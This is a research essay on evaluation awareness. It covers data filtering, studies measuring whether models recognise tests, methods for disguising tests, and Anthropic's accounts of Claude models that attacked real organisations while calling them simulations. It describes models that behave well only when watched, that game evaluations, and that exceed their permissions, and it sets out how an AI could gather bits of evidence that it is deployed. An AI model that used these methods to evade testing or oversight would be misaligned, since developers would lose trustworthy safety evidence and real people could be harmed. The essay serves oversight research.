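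Filtering can't keep a language model ignorant of people, because people wrote nearly everything it reads. A filter could target a narrower subject, which is how developers train and test AI. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) includes this knowledge in its definition of situational awareness. A situationally aware model knows in detail how developers build and test models like itself, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that these facts apply to it. A model without the last kind of knowledge is like an actor with amnesia, who might read about his own illness in a newspaper and not reach for his medicine because he doesn't know the story is about him. The paper points out that academic papers, published code and tweets all describe how AI tests work. A filter would try to remove such documents before training.

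### How a filter decides what to remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter built to remove text related to biological weapons. The first step is a blocklist. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This step takes little compute, but it can flag harmless documents, since a history of medicine may well mention two pathogens.

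In the second step, a classifier, which is a small network trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain unwanted material. Developers remove every document that scores above a threshold they set. In the final stage of pretraining, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared almost half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

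A lower threshold removes more of the documents that developers want to filter out, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents includes 100,000 about how developers test AI. With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 99% of these and wrongly flag 5% of everything else. Developers would then discard about five million harmless documents, and 1,000 documents about testing would remain. With a high threshold, the classifier might catch 80% and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everything else. Developers would then discard about 100,000 harmless documents, but 20,000 documents about testing would remain.

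When a filter removes harmless documents, developers lose useful training data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, notes that filtering removes data when developers want ever more of it. The loss may also affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters against harmful text made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in training data. A filter for text about AI testing would probably remove a good deal of writing on software testing and statistics, which developers want their models to know.

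Developers can reduce the loss by removing only individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medical knowledge and found that it reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better in larger models. In the largest, filtering made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient. This is some evidence against Christiano's worry that hiding a fixed set of facts works less well as AI improves. But the study compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, and the filtered models may still have got better at medicine as they grew.

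### Inferring what no document states

Even a perfect classifier would leave hints in the text because, as Christiano argued, the things people make reveal facts about their makers that nobody wrote down. Whether the hints matter depends on how well a model can piece them together. Out-of-context reasoning is the use of facts from training data that the prompt doesn't repeat. In its harder form, the model must infer a fact that no training document states.

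Berglund and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit, and fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on descriptions such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German". Without ever showing it an example of Pangolin answering, they asked it to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model showed the described habit at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a model without the extra training, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17%.

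They also split the information between documents. One document said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answered in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model reached 9% accuracy, and accuracy generally rose with model size.

In a further experiment, they rewarded a small model for writing film reviews. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point and a reply in German earned 10, but the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model trained on the descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Another model, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never learned to answer in German. The comparison is in effect a small test of filtering, and the filtering worked. It was easy to do, however, because no other document linked Pangolin to German.

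*Connecting the Dots* (2024) presents a harder case for a filter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about how far "City 50337" is from known cities, for example 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third identifies the right one. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added errors to the distances, so the model had to combine many statements. They trained it on five hidden cities at once, with 5,045 statements about each.

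When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also pick out a typical local dish from a list. No training document said that City 50337 was Paris, so a filter that removed every document identifying the city would have removed nothing.

The researchers also trained models on documents that each reported one flip of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so each document contained very little evidence. Models trained on the 80% coin generally gave more weight to the answer "80%" than models trained on the other coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. Models can therefore combine small pieces of evidence during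 training as well as in use.

This can also happen without the model writing down any reasoning that anyone could check. GPT-3.5 apparently worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, because it did much worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

These tasks were artificial. Each hidden city had its own label, and thousands of documents dealt with nothing else. Models trained on a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions identified the functions poorly, though better than chance. In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could do anything similar where safety was at stake. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can't do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

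In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added millions of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data, where they made up about 1% of the total. When asked what an AI assistant would do in various situations, the model chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. A fairly small model can thus pick up a general expectation about AI from scattered text and apply it to new cases. But these documents described good behaviour openly, so the experiment doesn't show how well newer models infer things that aren't stated in any document.

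### Removing knowledge about biological weapons

O'Brien and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether filtering produces lasting ignorance. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They then asked the models harmless questions that overlap with dangerous knowledge, on subjects such as dual-use virology.

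It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know, because a model can get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell too, though not as far. In tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

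The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier safeguards typically failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but had no such effect on the filtered models because they lacked that knowledge to begin with.

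*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports a more modest result. Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on questions about harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and left useful abilities intact.

All of these figures concern knowledge of weapons. The researchers didn't measure whether any model could tell testing from deployment, and there are reasons to expect a filter to be less effective at preventing that. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, but they expect attackers to struggle to find good data. The weapons-related texts and questions that the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas text about AI testing is free and plentiful. Developers even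 supply some of it after pretraining, when they train a model to give accurate answers about what it is.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology in addition to filtering out accurate biology. This didn't help, and the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Developers who planted false accounts of AI testing might have the same problem. They would also have to make the false accounts look trustworthy. In one of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news sources contradicted each other, and one was right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow that source in 92% of cases.

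### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so filtering had not removed their ability to understand and use the facts it had kept out of training.

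This is a limited problem for weapons, because someone who can give a model the right paper already has the paper. A company that runs a model on its own computers could also let only trusted users look up the removed facts.

In ordinary use, a deployed model receives evidence about whether it is in training or deployment, without anyone having to look for it. Users mention the news, complain about the last answer and paste in web pages. A researcher who asks for a summary of a paper on AI testing gives the model the information that the filter removed, and a model with a search tool can find the paper itself.

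A single web page could help a filtered model tell deployment from testing. Suppose that made-up email addresses ending in "example.com" appear in 20% of tests and 1% of real tasks. A task with such an address then gives 4.3 bits of evidence for a test, and a task without one gives about 0.3 bits for deployment. A filtered model sees the same addresses as any other model but hasn't learned that they are evidence of a test. Once it reads a page explaining that testers use them, it can start adding up this evidence across tasks. It would then need about 40 real tasks, on average, to accumulate ten bits in favour of deployment.

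Developers test a model before they release it, so a filtered model might behave well in every test because it can't recognise one, then learn about tests from its users. The earlier results would then be little evidence of how it behaves, as with an AI released from a sealed simulation. Developers could include an account of AI testing in the prompt for some tests and see whether the model behaves differently, although such a prompt is itself a strong hint that the model is being tested.

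The damage is limited because most language models don't learn permanently from their conversations. Unless a model has some form of memory, it loses the page when the conversation ends, and the evidence has to build up again from scratch. This helps more with short chats than with an AI agent that works on one project for weeks.

Circuit breaking did stop models from using facts in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of their defences worked when they fine-tuned a model on the unwanted subject and then gave it the abstracts.

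### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Filtering by date ought to be easier than filtering by subject, because most documents have a date. Researchers who test forecasting methods on past events need models whose training data doesn't include the outcomes. If a forecast is set before Enron's collapse, an ordinary model might still connect "Enron" with "bankrupt". *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced models trained only on text published before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several other families of date-limited models, including one with a separate model for every year from 1999 to 2024.

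The models with the earliest cutoff dates come closest to what Cannell wanted, since their training text contains nothing about digital computers or AI tests. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. Teaching the model to follow instructions posed another problem, because developers usually train models for this on answers written by people today or by modern AI. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this", came from a passage in an old source.

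To measure what had leaked through, they asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events, some before each model's cut-off and some after. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail about the event. The looser one required only the correct detail.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Later events, strict | Later events, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
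| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Very little information about later events seems to have leaked into these models, but most of them also knew very little about the earlier events they were supposed to know. TimeCapsuleLLM passed the test for later events, but it also failed on earlier ones. A model that recalls only 6% of what it was meant to learn may contain many leaked facts that it can't recall either. Talkie's results are more informative because it recalled about a third of the earlier events. It said something correct about roughly nine of 1,025 later events and never gave the right year. A few of those answers could be good guesses, since each question described the event.

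*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, as trained only on text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues note that it still correctly identifies the US president in 1936. Their own model had learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to library catalogues that date a journal by its first issue, so a journal founded in 1900 could bring in volumes from decades later. Filtering by subject matter will probably let through more than filtering by date, because text that would help a model recognise a test can't be identified by its date or a fixed vocabulary.

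The loss of ability was large. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77%. The modern wording of test questions may explain some gaps of this kind. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%.

Telling a modern model to forget would be much cheaper than training a new one on filtered text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52% gap to true ignorance. Training a model to ignore what it knows works better. In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) rewarded models for reasoning only from facts available before a given date, which reduced leakage of later facts from between 2% and 13% to between 0.6% and 3.7%. Such a model still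 has the later facts but has learned not to use them. If a model learned in the same way not to use its knowledge of tests, there would be no guarantee that it would keep ignoring that knowledge in deployment.

Luo and colleagues measured knowledge of history, so their results don't show whether a model trained on text up to 1913 could tell a test from a real request. It might do better than its training text suggests, because people in 1913 knew about school examinations, and a question that asks what an event was and what year it took place sounds much like an exam question.

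### Filtering out text about AI

An experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest to removing a model's knowledge of how training differs from deployment. They trained a model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Their blocklist covered general writing about AI, as well as unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

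The filtered model also behaved better, at least in its answers to questions. When asked what an AI assistant would do in situations that tempt it to deceive people or avoid shutdown, it chose the harmful option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On the second set of questions, the figures were 22% and 40%.

These questions measure what a model expects an AI to do, and a model can give better answers without being any worse at recognising a test. Tice and colleagues' main results don't cover how well models recognise tests. However, they suggest that developers might want to remove detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning, even if they leave other text about AI alone, because those discussions could help the model work out when someone is watching.

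Tice and colleagues have released their models, so others could measure how filtering affects knowledge of the regime. They could show the filtered and unfiltered models the same mixture of test prompts and real requests, and compare how well the two kinds of prompt can be told apart by a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested kept some internal distinction between evaluation and deployment. If a probe did equally well on the filtered and unfiltered models, the distinction would have to come from something other than reading about AI, such as the style of the prompts. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with a description of AI testing in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology abstracts. A null result should be interpreted cautiously, because models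 this small may not use such knowledge even when they have it.

Filtering also conflicts with adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which reduced harmful choices much further in the same study. Many of those documents show an AI considering a harmful action, explaining why it would be wrong and deciding against it. Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model learned almost nothing about such situations, including how to handle them. Adding these documents gives a model more text about AI and the situations it may face, and some of that text could help it recognise a test.

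## Safety tests made to look like real use

Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning what tests look like. Testers can also make their tests look like ordinary use. Developers rely on safety tests when deciding whether to release a model, and a test that the model recognises can mislead them.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, in different ways. Some ask the model whether a conversation is a test. Others count how often it raises the possibility unprompted, or check whether it behaves differently when it does. A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

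### Asking models to pick out the tests

Most of this work builds on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which an AI uses tools to carry out a task instead of just chatting.

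Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They wrote or borrowed 20 yes-or-no questions, some directly about testing and others about, for example, whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the few questions that worked best. Twelve models then scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Anthropic has produced newer models since, so 0.89 is probably not the limit.

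A low score can also mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did no better than chance on another, and using the same questions for every model lowered scores by up to 0.08.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are worse at telling tests from real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open models 500 chats of the kind Needham and colleagues had used, and 24 of the models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the earlier study. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mattered more than size. It raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised them by about 0.07.

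Much of this ability was a reaction to format. Test questions often look like exam questions, and real requests usually don't. Nayan and colleagues therefore used another 5,733 prompts, with tests and real requests each appearing in both styles. The best score fell to 0.622. One 9-billion-parameter model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labeled nearly everything in exam style as a test, including the real requests.

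An AUROC can be converted into bits if the model's scores for tests and for real use form two bell curves of equal width. The conversion is approximate, and the scores come from different sets of transcripts, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models.

| Result | AUROC | Best accuracy at even prior odds | Average evidence per transcript | Independent transcripts for ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
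| Best open model, both styles mixed | 0.622 | 59% | 0.14 bits | 72 |
| Best open model, ordinary chats | 0.714 | 66% | 0.46 bits | 22 |
| Weakest of the twelve models | 0.76 | 69% | 0.72 bits | 14 |
| People | 0.819 | 74% | 1.2 bits | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 81% | 2.2 bits | 5 |
| Best agentic result of 2025 | 0.95 | 88% | 3.9 bits | 3 |

One transcript would give even the best open model in the first row about 20 times as much evidence as one flip of the slightly biased coin in the first section. A model can accumulate this evidence only if it has some memory of earlier conversations.

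### What models bring up by themselves

A model may be able to answer such questions without considering them while it works. Researchers can check this when a model writes out its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed.

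In a March 2026 post, OpenAI traced the habit in its older reasoning model o3 to a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded success at tasks, before safety training began. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training tasks included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

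OpenAI sees these remarks as part of a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that the scenario doesn't mention. In one test, the model was told not to use code for its calculations, reasoned that someone might be able to see whether it had, and decided to obey. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in deployment. Metagaming also rose on tests of ability, and it rose even where the model's reasoning didn't get longer.

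Later safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. In a test with an impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing these thoughts down.

Metagaming is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its programming tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed examples showed a model recognising that it was deployed.

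### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model doesn't always behave better in tests when it talks about them more. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model fills in a private survey about its wishes and must then give a safety board a copy. Over the same stage of training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

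In another test, the model learns that a high score will block its release. Between the earlier stage and the finished o3, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. During the earlier stage, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased in this test but not in a version where a *low* score would block release. It seems to have raised the subject mainly when it was relevant to what the model might gain or lose. OpenAI also cites an earlier paper by Schoen and colleagues, which found that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved.

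Nayan and colleagues used a simpler method, adding different labels to the same harmful request. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of the requests when there was no label, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models were thus more careful in both cases. Individual results varied widely. One model's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the request was called hypothetical, but only 21 of 140 combinations of model and label showed a statistically significant effect.

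A model given a label doesn't have to recognise the test by itself, so these results don't show what it would do after recognising one unaided. They do show that developers can't infer one ability from another. When Nayan and colleagues compared their measures across models, only one of 15 correlations was significant, a correlation of −0.79 between how well a model recognised tests and how well it resisted such labels.

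### Editing the clues out of prompts

If models recognise tests by their format, testers can change the format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as made-up websites. In models with about 12 billion, this share fell to about 60%, and in roughly 35% of the reasons the model said it remembered a known test or had worked out the prompt's purpose.

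Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts that the small models had confidently classified as tests, replacing telltale wording with wording more typical of real requests. After this, the small models' classification changed to "deployment" 48.2% of the time on average, ranging from 39% to 59.5% across models. Also changing the models' internal activations raised the average to about 70%.

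These rates probably overstate the benefit. The researchers chose prompts on which the models were already confident, and some of those verdicts might have changed after any rewording. A model that had started to call everything "deployment" would also have got a perfect score. Researchers would have to mix rewritten tests with real requests and measure the AUROC again to find out whether rewriting hides the difference between them.

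Nayan and colleagues also tried rewriting. Even a neutral paraphrase made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate at telling tests from real use, though it made others more accurate. When stronger rewriting drove a model's answers below chance, a probe could still detect the difference almost perfectly from the model's internal activations, so the model had the evidence but didn't use it in its answers.

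All six models in Singh and Chaudhary's study are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. If the trend continues, removing telltale wording will be less effective at disguising tests from larger models, because a model that infers why someone would send a particular request can recognize a test without that wording.

### Building tests from real work

Testers can avoid inventing details by starting from real conversations. In one method, they take a real user's conversation with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own.

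However, the earlier model's replies can still affect how much a session looks like a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge how much one another's real work sessions looked like tests. Sessions with Claude models got an average test score of 0.41 across all judges, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Replacing the last reply, or even up to nine messages, didn't remove this difference. Li and colleagues traced it mainly to the models' style, not to what users had asked for.

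They recommend using conversations with models from the same family. A new model has no real conversations of its own before release, so its predecessor's are the closest substitute. The experiment measured a leftover clue, but did not measure how much harder these conversations are to recognise as tests than ordinary tests are.

A 2026 forum essay by Vojta and a colleague, Tomáš, recommends testing AI systems on work that the testers actually do. To test whether a model would sabotage AI research, an outside academic would have to invent an entire laboratory, whereas an AI company already has one with real data and projects. The academic could instead test whether a model gives bad advice on a grant proposal.

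Such a test still has to be isolated from the real world so that a failure does no real damage. Vojta's grant proposal shows how this can go wrong. The academic will probably submit the real proposal right at the deadline and run the test afterwards, so the testers have to hide the date, the confirmation email and every other sign that the proposal has been submitted. This is manageable for one proposal but might not be for months of work inside a company.

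### Situations that cost too much to stage

Vojta's main argument is that a capable AI could recognise some real situations by judging how hard they would be to fake. The argument concerns an AI that has harmful aims, plans ahead and knows roughly how developers test it. If someone tells such an AI in one sentence that it can now take over a country, the message is almost certainly a test, because writing it takes a minute. But if the AI has worked for months with a company's private records and they are all consistent, few testers would have had the resources to fake them.

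An AI can use the cost of staging a situation to estimate how probable its observations would be in a test, which helps determine how many bits of evidence they provide. If hardly any tester would pay for a situation, it is very unlikely in testing, so meeting it is strong evidence of deployment. The AI doesn't need to find a specific mistake in the test.

Vojta adds that testers must make every detail agree with every other detail, which quickly gets harder as the scene grows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that any two facts in a staged scene have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contradicting each other, that real scenes contain no contradictions, and that the AI would notice any contradiction.

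| Facts in the scene | Pairs of facts | Chance that a staged scene has no contradiction | Evidence of reality if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 99.6% | 0.006 bits |
| 100 | 4,950 | 61% | 0.7 bits |
| 300 | 44,850 | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | practically zero | 72 bits |

The essay contains no data, and Vojta calls its central claim a conjecture. Proving it would require a precise account of how the effort a test takes grows with the complexity of the task, which nobody has. The numbers above also overstate how easily the AI could spot a test, since real records contain mistakes too and testers can use software to find contradictions before the AI does.

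A commenter objected that an AI can't estimate the cost of staging a test without knowing when the test takes place. Developers might run it years after the model's training data ends, when staging has become cheap. They could also invent the surroundings as they go and rewind whenever the AI notices a contradiction. Vojta agreed that developers should test older models this way, but doubted that rewinding would be easy in complex situations. Testers would have to go back constantly, sometimes a long way and often without knowing what had made the AI suspicious. They might find it easier to build most of the scene properly.

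The difficulty of making a test realistic depends less on the amount of detail than on what the AI can do with it. A company can replay a thousand pages of saved real records with almost no effort, and they will be as consistent as they were the first time. This becomes hard when the AI can write to the people mentioned in the records, look up related facts or run new experiments, because the testers then have to invent answers that fit everything else. The argument is therefore stronger for AI agents with wide access than for systems that receive a file and return a judgement.

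### Why rare certainty is enough

Vojta considers deployment awareness, an AI's ability to become confident that a situation is real, more important than evaluation awareness. The two affect testers very differently.

An AI that misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test will misbehave in about ten out of a thousand tests if it recognises 99% of them. Its chance of getting through all thousand without misbehaving is 0.004%, so testers will catch it even if they disguise only a few of their tests well.

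Suppose an AI behaves well unless it is certain that it is deployed, and it is certain in one real situation in a thousand but never in a test. The developers will see only good behaviour, however many tests they run. If people use the AI a million times a day, it could misbehave about a thousand times a day. Making the tests more realistic doesn't help, because the AI doesn't need to recognise a test to behave well in it.

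The usual measurements would miss this. If one real transcript in a thousand is unmistakably real and the rest look exactly like tests, the AUROC is 0.5005, about the same as guessing. A tester who had rewritten prompts until a model's score fell to 0.5 might conclude that the problem was solved. The tester would learn more by asking the model which few transcripts it is most certain are real and checking whether it is right.

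OpenAI points out that a deployed model might behave well only where it expects monitoring, so such an AI's behavior could depend on more than its certainty about deployment. It might misbehave with a customer that has strict privacy rules, for example, because it concludes that the customer keeps few records. Tests that hid the regime perfectly wouldn't reveal this unless they also varied whether anyone seemed to be watching.

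Even tests identical to real use would miss some misbehaviour. If an AI misbehaves at random and developers run one test before each use, its first lapse is as likely to come in real use as in a test. Vojta calculates that with N tests before each use, the odds are N to 1 that the first lapse comes in a test. A large N would be reassuring, but developers are unlikely to test before every use.

### Limiting information in tests and in deployment

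Because detail helps an AI tell that a situation is real, Vojta considers showing the AI less of it. The limit has to be the same in tests and deployment, because limiting detail only in tests makes deployment easier to recognize. For example, if high-stakes tests never include internet access and deployment does, internet access becomes a clear sign of deployment.

Developers could cut off a source of information or reduce its quality to what testers can fake. If testers can produce only blurry video, for instance, the deployed AI would also get a blurry camera. Developers could also give the AI only the information its task requires. Or they could refuse some of its requests for information in both tests and deployment, so that it can't tell from a refusal whether it is being tested.

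Suppose testers can convincingly answer 90% of an AI's requests and must refuse the rest. If nobody refuses anything in deployment, a run of 100 answered requests gives the AI about 15 bits of evidence that it is deployed. Under such a policy, staff would have to refuse 10% of requests in deployment too. The AI then couldn't use the number of refusals to tell testing from deployment, but it would have to work without a tenth of what it asks for.

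Vojta expects people to grant too many requests when they are in a hurry. If they refused only 5%, the AI would gain about 0.024 bits per request and need roughly 415 requests to collect ten bits. An agent might make that many in a day.

Testers and deployment staff must also refuse the same kinds of request. Testers would refuse requests they can't fake answers to, which often ask for fresh, specific facts about the real world. Deployment staff would have to refuse those too, even though the AI may need the facts. Vojta is therefore sceptical about this approach for the most important tasks, such as running a company, which requires knowing about the company.

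Limiting an AI's information seems most practical for narrow tasks that already require little interaction, which are also the tasks where it can do the least harm. For example, a system that checks insurance claims could receive each claim in a standard form and work without internet access or a way to ask questions. It would lose little that it needed, and testers could replay old claims in the same form.

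Another suggestion is to add errors to deployment so that errors in a test no longer stand out. Vojta rejects this because developers can imitate only the flaws they know about, and can't safely put errors into information that matters for the task. A more promising idea is to explain the problem to the AI, ask it not to examine its surroundings more than the task requires, and ask it to report if it becomes sure whether it is in a test or real use. Developers could treat violations of these requests as a warning sign. But some tasks would reveal the answer even to an AI that wasn't looking for it, so a well-behaved AI would trigger the warning too.

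### Real systems taken for parts of a test

An AI can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

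According to the July account, the models mistook the real systems for parts of the exercise, but they reacted differently when they saw signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. In two of those runs, it did so because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. It published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

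One of Mythos 5's reasons for suspecting a test was that the computers it saw gave the year as 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain why this seemed suspicious, but a model whose training data ends earlier might well mistake the real date for a fake one. It would then treat a real sign of deployment as evidence of a test, because it has the wrong idea of what deployment looks like.

In September, Anthropic revised this account and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier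 history were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission.

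Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When researchers questioned the model about it, it called the real machine a purpose-built target 79% of the time and a real machine that was part of the exercise 21%, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The model never suggested that the machine belonged to an uninvolved third party.

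The revision also affects studies that count how often models write that they are being tested. A model may write "this is a simulation" because it believes it, or because the claim lets it finish its task. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made the environment seem simulated.

### Making tests and reality indistinguishable

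If developers made tests indistinguishable from real use, an AI that encountered a real system would have good reason to think it was in a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. An AI that started from this rate would put the odds at about 23,500 to 1 against a target being real, and would need 14.5 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Realistic tests make that evidence harder to get. Anthropic notes that tests of hacking skills often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of a test.

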